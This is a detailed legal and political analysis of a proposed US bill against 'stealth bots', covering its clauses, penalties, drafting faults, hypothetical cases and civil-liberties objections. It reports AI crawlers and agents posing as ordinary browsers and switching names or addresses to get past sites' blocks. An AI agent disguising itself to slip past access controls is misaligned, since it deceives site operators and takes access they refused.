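According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Luján's party will decide what the Senate votes on, and Wicker will lose his chairmanship. The obvious adjustment is for Luján to lead, with Wicker as the Republican partner. Two of the three original House sponsors are Republicans, so the publishers will probably look for more Democratic sponsors there.

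The bill still needs Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need four more votes even if they all agreed. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. A bill with a senior Republican's name on it has a better chance than most of becoming law, and this seems to be the best thing Wicker can offer the publishers next year.

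The change of majority may help at the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington, its senior Democrat, is in line to chair it. Her own bill would stop companies from training AI on certain labeled content without the owner's consent, which goes further than disclosure. She is clearly open to the publishers' complaint, though that doesn't commit her to this bill.

Getting the bill onto the agenda may be harder than getting votes for it. Democrats won the election partly on AI, and Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But voters had other AI issues in mind than copying from news sites. Crowell & Moring also leave it off their list of subjects on which they expect the new majorities to press for bills, which are data centers, the safety of the most advanced models, cybersecurity, workers,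 civil rights and national security. Incoming committee chairs have also promised a long series of investigations, starting with Nvidia, and the hearings will take time from the same members and staff who would have to work on legislation.

Congress hasn't settled who will be in charge of AI. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, hadn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, and some incoming chairs have been lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee on AI, lost the vote for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer hasn't said whether he supports the idea.

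The stealth bot bill's best chance could be as part of a broad AI bill, since a short disclosure rule is easy to add to a long text. One candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican coauthor. Her new version would override state AI laws only where they are weaker than the federal one, according to Politico reporting summarized by Lau and colleagues. The News/Media Alliance has been promoting the stealth bot bill as a single national standard, so it would have to decide whether to accept stricter state rules.

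## What the bill prohibits, clause by clause

The clauses analyzed below come from the House text. Luján's office has published the Senate bill as a PDF, and it could differ in any clause, including the size of the penalty. The two bills share a title, and Daly and Noble describe the Senate version in much the same terms as supporters use for the House one. Companion bills are often identical, but the Senate sponsors had nearly four months of criticism to respond to before they introduced theirs.

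The copy of the bill on Representative Lee's website is headed "U.S. House of Representatives" and dated 17 July, six days before Lee introduced the bill. It is seven widely spaced pages long, and section 2 takes up nearly all of it. That section opens with two prohibitions, whose wording matches Brown's quotations from the introduced version.

### Burdening a website with a stealth bot

The first clause prohibits a person from deploying or directing a stealth bot, or causing one to be deployed. A stealth bot is roughly a bot that hasn't disclosed its identity and purpose. The person violates the clause only if the manner of access is "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" a site or another online service in its operations, whether technical or commercial.

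Damage and impairment are close to what the California Supreme Court required in Intel v. Hamidi, and a bot that takes one page every few minutes causes neither. "Burden" is much easier to prove. Every request burdens a server a little, so a court would have to decide how much is enough, and as Bailey and Vartanian complain, the bill sets no standard. The FTC wouldn't have to prove that a site had slowed down, only that this was reasonably likely. It also wouldn't have to prove that the operator meant any harm.

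For publishers, the word "commercial" probably matters more than "technical". TollBit reads "commercial" as covering the harm to a business when someone takes and resells its content. A newspaper whose articles turn up in a chatbot's answers may lose readers and license fees even if the bot took only ten pages a day. If those losses count as a commercial burden, the load on the newspaper's server hardly matters.

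An AI company would answer that the burden has to come from how the bot accessed the site. When a chatbot replaces a visit, the harm comes later, from the use of the page, and the publisher would have lost just as much if the bot had identified itself. The publisher would reply that it would then have blocked the bot or charged for access. The publisher seems to have the better argument if it blocks the company's declared bots, because then the disguise is what got the bot in. A site that admits every declared bot would have a weaker argument.

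The clause covers access to "a website" that is likely to burden "a website", so the burdened site can be different from the one the bot visited. Reddit accuses SerpApi of copying Reddit posts from Google's search results. Those bots visit Google, but some of the commercial harm may fall on Reddit, and the literal wording covers that harm. The drafters may not have intended this, since changing the second "a website" to "that website" would rule it out.

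### Posing as a human for generative AI

Under the second prohibition, a person may not intentionally "misrepresent, conceal, or obscure the nature of the bot" so that it appears to be a human user, if this is for use in connection with a generative AI model or service. This prohibition applies even if there is no burden.

Here the FTC has to prove intent instead. That is easy if an operator switched to Chrome's user-agent string the day after a site blocked its declared bot. It is harder if a programmer automated an ordinary copy of Chrome and left the string unchanged, since the string correctly identifies the software as Chrome. The FTC would have to argue that the programmer concealed the bot's nature by not disclosing that the browser was automated.

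The second prohibition does not cover a bot that poses as Googlebot, because it is pretending to be another bot and not a person. It would still be a stealth bot, since its user-agent string is false, but the FTC would have to show a likely burden under the first prohibition. Some scrapers do use Google's name, so this is an odd result for a bill about deception.

The bill defines generative AI as AI "capable of generating content", and its examples include text, code, images and music. Because the definition depends on what a model can do rather than how it is used, a company that has a large language model sort web pages into categories is using generative AI, even if the only output is a label. The phrase "in connection with" is also broad, and seems to cover bots that collect training data, fetch pages for a chatbot's answers, or are controlled by a language model.

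### No general duty to disclose

No sentence in the House text requires anyone to disclose anything. Disclosure comes up only in the definition of a stealth bot, which prohibits nothing by itself. As Brown points out, the bill doesn't ban every unidentified bot. The offices of Rep. Laurel Lee and Rep. Valerie Foushee both nonetheless describe the bill as requiring AI crawlers to identify themselves and state their purpose. TollBit goes further and writes that the bill makes it illegal to run a stealth bot, and opponents use the same shorthand.

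A student who writes a bot to check a library's opening hours once a day, and never gives it a name, has made a stealth bot but violated neither prohibition. One request a day isn't a realistic burden, and the bot has nothing to do with generative AI. If the bill instead read "a person who operates a bot shall disclose its identity and purpose", the student could owe a penalty.

A company with a legal department would probably disclose anyway, because it can't know in advance what a judge would consider a burden. A bot that has made the full disclosure is no longer a stealth bot, so the first prohibition can't apply to it. The sponsors' description is therefore a fair prediction of how careful companies would behave, but it doesn't accurately describe what the FTC would have to prove against less careful ones.

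### What counts as a bot

The House bill defines a bot as any software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website or other internet source. Its examples are a crawler, spider, fetcher, client, user agent, AI agent, "or equivalent tool". The definition doesn't include the word "automated", so "client" and "user agent" cover ordinary browsers, as they do in the New York act.

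Most readers would still face little risk. The second prohibition can't harm them because they really are human users, and the first almost never would.

Ad blockers are a harder case because a reader who uses one loads an article from the publisher's server without bringing in advertising revenue. A publisher could call that a burden on its commercial operation, and the bill's wording doesn't obviously exclude it.

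A court would very probably refuse to read the bill as treating a person's browser as a bot. The second prohibition contrasts a bot with a "human user", which makes little sense if the person's browser is also a bot. Judges can also consider a word's ordinary meaning even when a statute defines it. In Bond v. United States (2014), a woman had put toxic chemicals on the car and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court decided that these weren't a "chemical weapon", although the statute's definition seemed to cover them. Still, it would be strange to leave the question to a judge when Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "automated".

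### What a bot would have to disclose

A bot avoids being a stealth bot by disclosing its identity and purpose. The House bill mentions a valid and accurate user-agent string for disclosing identity. The bot has to identify "itself", but unlike the New York act, the text doesn't clearly require it to name the company behind it. A scraping vendor could call its bot PageReader and give its purpose as retrieval for AI customers. A publisher could then block PageReader but wouldn't learn which AI company was buying the pages. The FTC could argue that a name nobody recognizes doesn't disclose an identity, and a court might agree.

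To state its purpose, the bot has to disclose "any proposed use" of the page's content. The examples include search indexing, text and data mining, training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of data), and retrieval-augmented generation (writing answers from retrieved pages). The word "proposed" makes this easier to comply with than the New York act's "could", because an operator only has to list the uses it plans.

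The bill also doesn't require a company to tell a site if it later finds a new use for the pages it collected. For example, a company could truthfully say in 2028 that it is collecting pages for a search index, then decide in 2030 to train a model on them.

The disclosure must be both "prior" and made "at the time access is requested". Information in the request itself probably satisfies both requirements, because the server receives it before sending the page, but a statement that appears only on the company's website might not. Among common practices, a link in the user-agent string, like the one in GPTBot's, probably comes closest to meeting the requirements, though a court would have to accept that the operator of a busy site "can access" a disclosure by following a link from its logs.

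HTTP has a "From" header, in which a bot can give an email address for whoever runs it, but it has no standard header for stating what the operator will do with the content. TollBit calls compliance technically very easy, which is true of giving a name. But engineers would have to agree on a vocabulary before bots could state their purpose in a form that thousands of sites can process automatically.

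### Who could sue, and whom

The FTC could sue in any federal district court for a civil penalty, an order to stop, or both. Being able to seek a penalty would expand the FTC's powers, because a company that violates the general ban on deception usually faces no penalty for a first offense. The agency could also use its existing powers under the FTC Act to demand documents and testimony before it sues.

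The same clause gives the FTC "the same jurisdiction" as under the FTC Act, which generally covers for-profit companies but not genuine nonprofits. So the FTC probably couldn't pursue a nonprofit archive, university or newsroom under the House bill, though this isn't certain because another clause lets the agency seek an order against "any person".

That word normally includes companies, but courts presume that it excludes governments. The bill would therefore probably not cover the free security scans that federal agencies run, which Bailey and Vartanian mention.

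State attorneys general, and other state officials and agencies, could sue when a violation harms or threatens their residents. They could seek a court order to stop the violation, or damages, restitution or other compensation for the residents, but civil penalties aren't on the list. Any penalties the FTC won would normally go to the US Treasury, so publishers could get money under the bill only through a state suit. An Ohio newspaper is presumably a resident of Ohio, but the state would have to put a figure on the newspaper's losses, which publishers have found difficult.

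The bill defines "State" to include the District of Columbia, the territories, and the more than 570 federally recognized Indian tribes. More than 600 governments could therefore bring a case, though most have never brought one about web traffic.

A state would have to notify the FTC before suing or, if that isn't feasible, immediately on filing. The FTC could then join the case and appeal the outcome. While a federal suit is pending, no state could sue the same defendant over the same violations. The text doesn't require a state that sued first to drop its case.

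Publishers themselves would have no new right to sue. The House bill doesn't mention one, and federal courts rarely infer a private right of action that Congress left out. Publishers would keep any claims they already have, because the bill preserves rights and remedies under other federal and state laws.

That clause could help them in California, where the unfair competition law lets people who have lost money or property sue over a business practice that breaks some other law. In Rose v. Bank of America (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a suit over violations of a federal banking law that customers could no longer enforce directly. A California publisher might bring a similar suit over violations of the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. It could seek a court order to stop the practice and the return of money or property, but not damages or the $53,000 penalty. The defendant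 might argue that the claim is really about copying and that copyright law overrides it.

The bill would give the FTC no power to write regulations under it. An agency could normally use regulations to define a "burden" or approve a format for disclosing a purpose. Without them, courts would have to settle most of the open questions. The FTC could still publish informal guidance, which doesn't bind courts, and it would keep its separate, much slower power to write rules about unfair or deceptive practices.

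The law would take effect 180 days after enactment and would not cover anything bots had taken before then. The government would have six years to sue, one more than the usual limit for federal civil penalties. That period would start at the violation, not its discovery, which favors bots that stay hidden for a long time.

### The penalty for 10,000 requests

AdExchanger reports that each violation would carry a fine of $53,000. That is the maximum, and a judge could set any lower amount. The maximum would rise with inflation every January. It nearly matches the FTC's existing maximum for violations of its rules and orders, which was $53,088 in 2025.

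The bill doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose a disguised bot sends 10,000 requests to one website over ten days.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole visit | 1 | $53,000 |
| Each day | 10 | $530,000 |
| Each request | 10,000 | $530 million |

Those 10,000 pages would cost $225 at TollBit's top price for a scraping service, $22.50 per 1,000 pages. The lowest maximum in the table is about 236 times that cost, and the highest is more than two million times.

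The number of violations may depend on which prohibition applies. The first bans deploying a stealth bot to access a website. An operator deploys a bot once and then lets it run, so the whole visit looks like a single violation. Sending the bot to 300 websites could be 300 violations, with a maximum penalty of $15.9 million. The second bans misrepresenting or concealing what the bot is. A bot that sends Chrome's user-agent string with each of 10,000 requests arguably does this 10,000 times.

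Counting violations by day also has some support. The FTC Act treats each day of certain continuing violations as a separate violation, and the House bill requires the FTC to enforce the bill as though the applicable terms of that act were part of it.

No one is likely to pay the largest figure. In the best-known case on how to count violations, Reader's Digest had sent nearly 18 million mailings that broke an FTC order. A federal appeals court agreed in 1981 that each mailing was a separate violation, but upheld a total penalty of just $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing. At that rate, the penalty for 10,000 requests would be about $1,000. When judges set penalties under the FTC Act, they consider how culpable the company was and what it can afford. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

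The range still matters because it affects settlements. A company that faces a theoretical maximum of $530 million has a strong reason to settle, even if its lawyers expect a judge to award a tiny fraction of that. A small operator would feel this pressure more than a large AI developer, which can afford to litigate the case to judgment.

### Drafting faults

The House text has several mistakes that a committee would normally fix. Two consecutive subsections of section 2 are labeled (b), one on the FTC and one on the states. The one on the states repeatedly refers to violations of "a regulation" issued under the bill, although the bill states a few lines earlier that it gives the FTC no authority to issue any. These references may be left over from a version that gave the agency that power, or from another bill used as a template.

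A later heading includes the word "severability", but the bill has no severability clause. Under such a clause, the rest of a law stays in force if a court strikes down part of it. Courts usually try to preserve the rest anyway, so the omission would not necessarily void the whole law. It would matter most in a constitutional challenge, if a judge objected to one of the prohibitions and had to decide whether the other could remain in force.

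The second prohibition also refers to "the bot" without having mentioned one, so it could mean the stealth bot in the first prohibition or any bot. This usually makes no difference, since a bot that poses as a person hasn't disclosed its identity. It could matter for a bot that gives its real name in the user-agent string but imitates a person in other ways, such as mouse movements, to get past a CAPTCHA. If that bot had also disclosed its purpose, its operator could argue that it wasn't a stealth bot and that the second prohibition didn't apply.

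Lee's office may have posted a copy that drafters corrected before introduction, and the Senate sponsors had another chance to fix it.

### Six bots under the House text

A **declared training crawler that ignores robots.txt** would be lawful under the House bill, which never mentions robots.txt. If the operator gives the crawler's real name and discloses that it collects pages for training, the crawler isn't a stealth bot, and neither prohibition applies however many pages it takes. Bailey and Vartanian make the same objection to the New York act, which a company could obey while sending a site 10,000 requests a minute. The site can block the crawler by name. If the operator then changes the name to get back in, the crawler becomes a stealth bot, and the evasion would help the FTC show that the crawler burdened the site.

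The company also has to disclose every proposed use of the pages, so saying "training" isn't enough if it also plans to use them in search answers.

The bill best fits an **AI search crawler that poses as a browser**. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of running such a crawler, and xAI's fetcher also sent browser strings in the university tests. If the service writes its answers with a language model, the second prohibition applies, and the FTC needs to show intent but not a burden. Changing the crawler's string and address when a site blocks it is good evidence of intent.

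The bill's test is whether the bot appeared to be human, so the company would gain little by arguing that the crawler was acting for a person who had asked a question. A search engine that only lists links and has no generative AI would have a better defense, because the FTC would have to use the first prohibition and prove a likely burden.

When an AI company hires a scraping vendor, both are possible defendants. The vendor deploys the bot, so the first prohibition covers it if the access is likely to burden a site. The vendor also chooses the disguise, so the second prohibition applies if the pages are for generative AI. A vendor with thousands of customers may say it didn't know what a particular customer wanted the pages for. The word "intentionally" clearly applies to the disguise, but it is less clear whether the vendor must also know about the AI use.

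The first prohibition covers customers who don't run a bot themselves but "direct" one or "cause" its deployment. An AI company that orders 10,000 articles from a vendor has arguably done that, and the clause doesn't require the company to know that the vendor's bots hide. Brown suggests that companies will need to ask their vendors how they collected the data, not only whether it was publicly available.

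The second prohibition has no such words. Although a violation of it is easier to prove against the vendor, it is harder to prove against the customer, because a customer that leaves the disguise entirely to the vendor may not have intentionally misrepresented anything.

An AI company could reduce its risk further by buying pages that the vendor had already collected, because a later purchase is unlikely to count as causing the bot's deployment. If the bill passed in this form, vendors would probably scrape first and sell afterward. That would work fairly well for training data but badly for today's news.

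An **AI agent that shops for a user** is a bot under the bill, which lists AI agents by name. It is less clear who is liable for the agent's actions. In Amazon v. Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit decided that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The House bill uses the broader verbs "deploy" and "direct", which could cover a company that supplies an agent and sends it instructions from its own servers. But a customer who tells the agent to buy shoes also directs it, and the text doesn't exempt customers. A shopper could therefore in theory be liable if the agent's visit was likely to burden the store.

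A purchase is normally good for a store, though Amazon would point out that the agent skips its advertising.

The second prohibition is a more serious risk for the company. If the company chose a user-agent string that identifies its language-model agent as Chrome so that the agent would pass for a person, it could violate this prohibition even if the agent places no burden on the store. The customer, who has probably never heard of a user-agent string, didn't intend any of this. In a browser such as Perplexity's Comet, where the person and the agent take turns, the company would have to change what the browser sends whenever the agent takes over, to be safe. The agent may also have to disclose its specific purpose, which could mean telling the store what the customer is planning before they have decided to buy.

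Whether the bill prohibits a **newsroom's disguised crawler** depends on a detail that reporters would be unlikely to consider. Suppose a newspaper sends a bot that poses as a series of ordinary customers to find out whether a travel site charges some visitors more than others. This is a stealth bot, and the bill has no exemption for journalism. Bailey and Vartanian cite a published investigation of Amazon as an example of work that needs this kind of anonymity.

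The newspaper should win under the first prohibition. A few thousand slow requests are unlikely to burden the travel site's servers, and although the published story might well hurt the site's business, that harm would come from the reporting, not the manner of access.

The newspaper could lose under the second prohibition if it used AI to analyze the results. A reporter who sorts the prices by hand in a spreadsheet isn't using generative AI. If the reporter has a chatbot extract the prices from the saved pages, the newspaper has intentionally made a bot look human, arguably for use in connection with a generative AI service, even though the bot behaves the same way in both cases. The FTC wouldn't have to show that the travel site was harmed. An agency with limited staff is unlikely to sue a newspaper over this, but a state attorney general who disliked the newspaper's coverage could rely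 on the same text.

A **web archive** would have little trouble complying if it used its crawler to identify itself and disclose that it preserves pages. It wouldn't have to predict what later readers might do with the copies, since only a "proposed use" counts. Archives sometimes save pages with an automated browser because many sites don't display properly without one. They would have to add their name and purpose to what that browser sends.

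A site can then block the archive. If the archive came back under a browser's name to save a page that a government or company was about to delete, it would be running a stealth bot. Saving a single page is hardly a burden, but copying a newspaper's whole site, including its paid articles, might be a commercial burden. The FTC probably wouldn't have jurisdiction over the archive because it is a nonprofit, but any state could still sue on behalf of a local publisher.

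## Objections from civil liberties groups and archives, and the replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published its case against the Senate bill on 23 November 2026, five days after Wicker and Luján introduced it. In it, Daly and Noble begin by conceding that badly configured or malicious bots can slow a website down or take it offline, and that this happens more often now because of AI. They object that the bill would unmask all bots to deal with the bad ones, which, in the words of their title, "hurts everyone else".

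EFF had been making this argument since the summer, but about the New York act. Noble (2026) attacked that act in *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web*, three days before the House bill came out, and 18 civil society groups sent Governor Hochul a letter about it in August. Bailey and Vartanian, one of whom works at the Internet Archive, argue against the state and federal measures together, which is a little unfair to the federal one because several of the objections don't apply to it.

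### Objections that apply only to New York

The 18 groups object most strongly to subpoenas. Their letter, which Alajaji and Noble quote at length, says New York would let publishers unmask a crawler's operator "without any showing of misconduct". The House bill gives publishers no such power, though the FTC could demand documents when investigating a possible violation. The letter also says New York would criminalize automated access, although the act's penalties are civil.

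Like NetChoice, EFF objects to requiring crawlers to disclose every possible future use of a page. Some crawlers could not do this. Common Crawl, for example, gives its collection away to anyone who wants it, so its pages could be used for almost anything. But the House bill requires disclosure only of proposed uses, so Common Crawl could comply by saying that it publishes web pages for research and AI training.

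The Internet Archive points out that New York's act protects only news sites, not Wikipedia or other libraries of knowledge that crawlers overload. The House bill protects every website, including the Archive's own.

The letter's main examples of useful disguise are two investigations of Amazon, and Bailey and Vartanian say that a journalist who did such work would break New York's law. Their argument is stronger against the federal bill. The House bill would apply to Amazon's store, but the New York act wouldn't because the store isn't a news outlet.

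No technology trade group appears to have taken a public position on either federal bill. NetChoice's letter is only about New York, and in it NetChoice says its views aren't necessarily those of every member. The closest thing to an industry position is that of Re:Create, a copyright coalition whose members have included technology trade associations, libraries and civil liberties groups. According to Brown, Re:Create argued in July that the House bill would interfere with reporting on dynamic pricing and algorithmic discrimination.

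### Is the problem anonymity or excessive crawling?

EFF's main argument is that bots overload servers by requesting too many pages, whatever names the bots use. Bailey and Vartanian add that identifying a crawler doesn't reduce the number of requests it sends or get the publisher paid for its articles.

A bot's name is also poor evidence that it behaves well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports data from the security company Cequence on visits between May and November 2026. Of the visits that used the names of Perplexity's agents, 63% were probing for secrets such as keys and configuration files. Any bot can use another's name, so this doesn't implicate Perplexity. Cequence advises websites to judge agents by their behavior rather than their names. This is close to EFF's position, though Cequence sells businesses protection from bots.

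EFF would prefer technical measures against aggressive crawling. Anonymity doesn't cause the load, but it defeats the most common and cheapest of these measures, a rate limit, which works only if the site can tell which requests come from the same visitor. Suppose a newspaper allows each visitor 60 pages an hour. A crawler that gives its own name gets 60. If the same crawler calls itself Chrome and spreads its requests over 1,000 home connections, it can take 60,000 without any address going over the limit. If the newspaper cut the limit to five, the crawler would still get 5,000, and human readers would start to hit the limit.

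Supporters describe the same problem less precisely. The op-ed in the San Saba News says publishers are playing "bot Whac-a-Mole". The written justification for the New York act, which Tobitt quotes, adds that a server must process bots' requests before it can filter them, so publishers have to buy enough capacity for the peaks. That is true, but it partly supports EFF's side, because the server must also process the request of a bot that identifies itself and is refused.

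EFF's account also leaves out half of the publishers' complaint, the readers they lose to AI answers. Lindsay Van Kirk of the magazine publisher People Inc. said at an industry event in May that its articles were appearing in applications it had no relationship with. According to Digiday, Van Kirk said most of the unauthorized scrapers turned to home proxy networks when other methods failed. Rate limits would not stop that. EFF calls publishers' worries about traffic and advertising legitimate, but its July post doesn't name a policy that would address them.

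Opponents make a stronger argument when they say that a declared crawler could overload a site without breaking the law. Congress could fix this by deleting the word "stealth" from the first prohibition, which would then cover any bot likely to burden a website. That would be closer to what EFF says it wants. But EFF might well like the amended bill even less, because every declared crawler, including an archive's, would then face the same vague test of what counts as a burden.

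### The Markup and ProPublica on Amazon

In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated Amazon's "buy box", the offer a customer gets by clicking the main purchase button. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon's software picks one for the box. ProPublica built a tool that simulated an ordinary customer and tracked 250 popular products for several weeks. About three-quarters of the time, the box went to Amazon or to a seller that paid for Amazon's services, even when others were charging substantially less. A customer who bought all 250 products through the buy box would have paid nearly 20% more than the lowest available prices.

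The Markup, another nonprofit newsroom, studied Amazon's search results in 2021. Its crawlers ran about 3,500 popular searches and, as EFF notes, identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers. Amazon's own brands and products exclusive to its store made up about 6% of the products in the sample but appeared first in about 20% of the searches, often ahead of competitors with better ratings.

Both newsrooms had good reason to hide who they were. If Amazon had known, it could have blocked their tools or shown them different results, and the reporters might never have found out. Companies have used similar tactics before. The New York Times revealed in 2017 that Uber had used a program called Greyball to recognize officials who were investigating it and show them a fake version of its app, with cars that didn't exist.

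The two Amazon investigations would probably have been lawful under the House bill, since neither newsroom needed generative AI. However, a reporter who repeated them today might well use it.

Some of the opponents' other examples are weaker, because far fewer projects need to disguise a bot than need to use one. Bailey and Vartanian cite a 2022 Wall Street Journal investigation that analyzed more than 31,000 financial disclosures from 12,000 senior federal employees. It found that nearly a quarter of federal officials had traded stock in industries that their agencies regulated. Bailey and Vartanian say the Journal relied on scraping, but a bot that downloads public forms can usually identify itself without changing their contents. The Journal's owner, News Corp, supports the bill. Ordinarily, a bot could also identify itself in another project they mention, which checks a million websites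 for features that shut out disabled people.

### Sites that block their critics

If bots had to identify themselves, any company could recognize researchers' bots and block them automatically. EFF's example is Facebook, which shut down the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation and, EFF says, demanded that they take down published research. Bailey and Vartanian also mention environmental researchers who fear retaliation from the companies they investigate.

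Supporters can reply that the bill gives websites no new right to block anyone. Sites can already turn away any bot they recognize, and many that can't tell a researcher from an AI company already try to block both. EFF calls the ability to choose which bots to admit a veto over lawful public access, but publishers regard it as the purpose of the bill. The News/Media Alliance promotes the bill as a way for publishers to "control their own content".

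The House text restricts researchers less than this exchange suggests. A researcher whom a site has blocked by name could still make light use of the site with software that identifies itself as a browser, provided generative AI played no part. That condition is hard to meet because language models have become a standard tool for classifying large numbers of posts.

The obvious amendment would exempt journalism and research, but it would be hard to draft because AI companies also do research and some of their training data comes from nonprofits. Stability AI, for example, trained its first image models on data compiled by LAION, a German nonprofit. A safer amendment would exempt bots that study how a site treats its visitors. That would cover both of the Amazon investigations but very little scraping for AI.

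### Security and privacy tools

EFF says that security professionals also need to collect pages anonymously. People who run phishing sites, such as fake bank login pages, often try to recognize security companies' scanners and show them something harmless. A scanner that identified itself would therefore see the harmless page instead of the login form shown to the bank's customers.

The bill contains no exemption for security work, and a scanner that poses as a person and uses a language model to check whether a page is fraudulent seems to fall within the second prohibition. Nobody expects the FTC to sue a company for scanning a fake bank's website, but a cautious company might still stop scanning this way or consult its lawyers every time. The delay would be nearly as bad as stopping, because phishing pages often last only a day or two.

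EFF has its own interest in this issue because it makes Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks trackers, the hidden scripts that follow people from one website to another. EFF uses an automated browser to learn which trackers are in use, and a tracker that recognized this browser could avoid detection by not tracking it. EFF would probably be safe under the House bill, because a brief visit doesn't burden a website and the FTC generally has no authority over nonprofits. A company that sold a similar product would have only the first protection.

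### Archives and small operators

The Internet Archive has asked Hochul to veto the New York act. It argues that sites could use mandatory identification to block archivists or retaliate against them, and that the real problem is "excessive, harmful scraping". According to Bailey and Vartanian, the Archive's Wayback Machine has saved more than a trillion web pages and supplied evidence in hundreds of court cases.

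In May 2023, 64 rented machines in Amazon's cloud began requesting tens of thousands of the Archive's scanned texts per second, and the site went down for about an hour. The Archive blocked those machines, but another 64 took over a few hours later. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, publicly asked people who wanted material in bulk to start slowly and get in touch. EFF could argue from this episode that the speed of the requests did the damage. Supporters of the bill could reply that Kahle had to appeal publicly because the Archive didn't know whom to contact.

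The Internet Archive already names its main crawler, which makes it easy to block. In August 2025, Reddit, which supports the bill, restricted the Archive's crawler to little more than Reddit's home page because AI companies had been getting Reddit posts from archived copies. The New York Times, another supporter, has also blocked the Archive's crawlers.

The bill might help the Archive, because it would also apply to bots that visit the Archive's site. The Archive could then recognize and refuse AI crawlers, and try to reassure publishers that those crawlers weren't getting their content through archived copies. How well that worked would depend on whether the worst scrapers complied.

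Smaller operators have more to lose, a point NetChoice made about startups in New York, which lack the lawyers to deal with vague rules. According to Brown, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, notes that bots have long done jobs such as accessibility audits and academic research. Many of these bots are tiny, and websites have never noticed them.

Suppose 5,000 such bots began sending their names and purposes to a local newspaper's site. Nobody there would have time to look them up, so the simplest policy would be to allow the dozen names the staff recognized and block the rest. That would let in Googlebot but shut out a new search engine. Some sites already do this, but it would become more tempting if every law-abiding bot identified itself.

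### The right to read without giving a name

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press. Courts have long held that it protects readers as well as speakers, and Bailey and Vartanian rely on that principle.

Bailey and Vartanian rely mainly on Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965). A federal law required the Post Office to hold foreign mail it considered communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued over a copy of the Peking Review. The Supreme Court struck the law down under the First Amendment because people might be afraid to ask the government for such mail. Bailey and Vartanian argue that requiring people to identify themselves before collecting public information burdens the same freedom.

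The comparison is imperfect. The postal law singled out political views and had the government keep track of who wanted to read them, while the bill treats all subjects alike and the disclosure goes to the website. The publisher of the Peking Review also wanted Lamont to have it, whereas a newspaper that has blocked AI crawlers doesn't want those crawlers to take its articles. The Court said in a 1976 case about drug prices that free speech "presupposes a willing speaker".

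Supporters can also cite Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes visitors to pornographic websites prove their age, even though adults lose some anonymity as a result. Opponents would answer that the ruling depended on the state's power to keep such material from children, a justification that does not apply to newspaper articles.

### Anonymous speakers and compelled disclosure

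The Court has protected anonymity more firmly for speakers. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and the Court struck down the fine in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995). But McIntyre was trying to persuade people, whereas a crawler mostly downloads content.

Legal scholars have thought more about bots that speak, such as automated accounts on social media. EFF (2018) raised serious First Amendment concerns about the "across the board" mandate in a 2018 California bill to make those accounts label themselves. The final law was much narrower, covering bots that deceive people to sell them something or influence their vote. *Regulating Bot Speech*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds a risk that enforcing disclosure laws will unmask anonymous speakers and that disclosure will make private censorship easier, though it says these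 laws look harmless at first because they don't themselves censor anything or unmask the person behind an account.

The FTC would have to find out who ran a stealth bot before it could sue. Websites, which the First Amendment doesn't bind, could use the disclosures to exclude critics.

The bill also requires people to disclose a bot's name and purpose, which raises the separate question of compelled speech. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that prevent customers from being misled. Supporters would say that a bot's name and purpose are such facts. But a request for a web page isn't an advertisement, and in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), which concerned notices in pregnancy clinics, the Court was much less willing to let states dictate what people say outside advertising.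 An AI company's statement that it collects pages for training seems close enough to commerce that Zauderer might apply, but a reporter's statement about an investigation does not.

### Gathering information in disguise

The Supreme Court has said several times that reporters have no general right to go wherever the news is, and it usually lets ordinary laws apply to them. In the 1990s, two ABC journalists used false résumés to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion and secretly filmed how it handled meat. A federal appeals court agreed that they had trespassed and had been disloyal employees, but left Food Lion with only two dollars in damages.

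First Amendment arguments for scraping have fared somewhat better in court. In Sandvig v. Sessions (2018), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination and feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A federal judge in Washington held that the First Amendment could plausibly protect their plan, including the scraping. Two years later the judge decided that the CFAA didn't cover the research and never settled the constitutional question.

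The most useful precedents for the bill may be rulings on state laws that make it a crime to enter a farm under false pretenses. Several states passed such laws, mainly to stop undercover videos of animal cruelty. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't punish a lie merely because it is a lie. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, struck down Idaho's version in 2018 because a lie told to gain entry may harm nobody. The Eighth Circuit upheld Iowa's in 2021, reasoning that entering private property by deception is itself a harm.

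A bot that calls itself Chrome to get past a block is doing something similar. The bill's first prohibition should survive under either approach because it applies only if the bot is likely to damage or burden a website. The second is more vulnerable because it punishes the disguise without requiring harm. A court in California might ask what harm Congress had in mind, while one in Iowa might not. The House text lets the FTC sue in "any district court", so the agency may have some choice of where to argue this, although a defendant could object.

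Opponents could also challenge the bill as vague. Courts require clearer language in laws that might discourage speech, and Bailey and Vartanian say researchers who can't tell what will "burden" a website may give up scraping altogether. The second prohibition doesn't use that word, but its phrase "in connection with" generative AI is hardly more precise.

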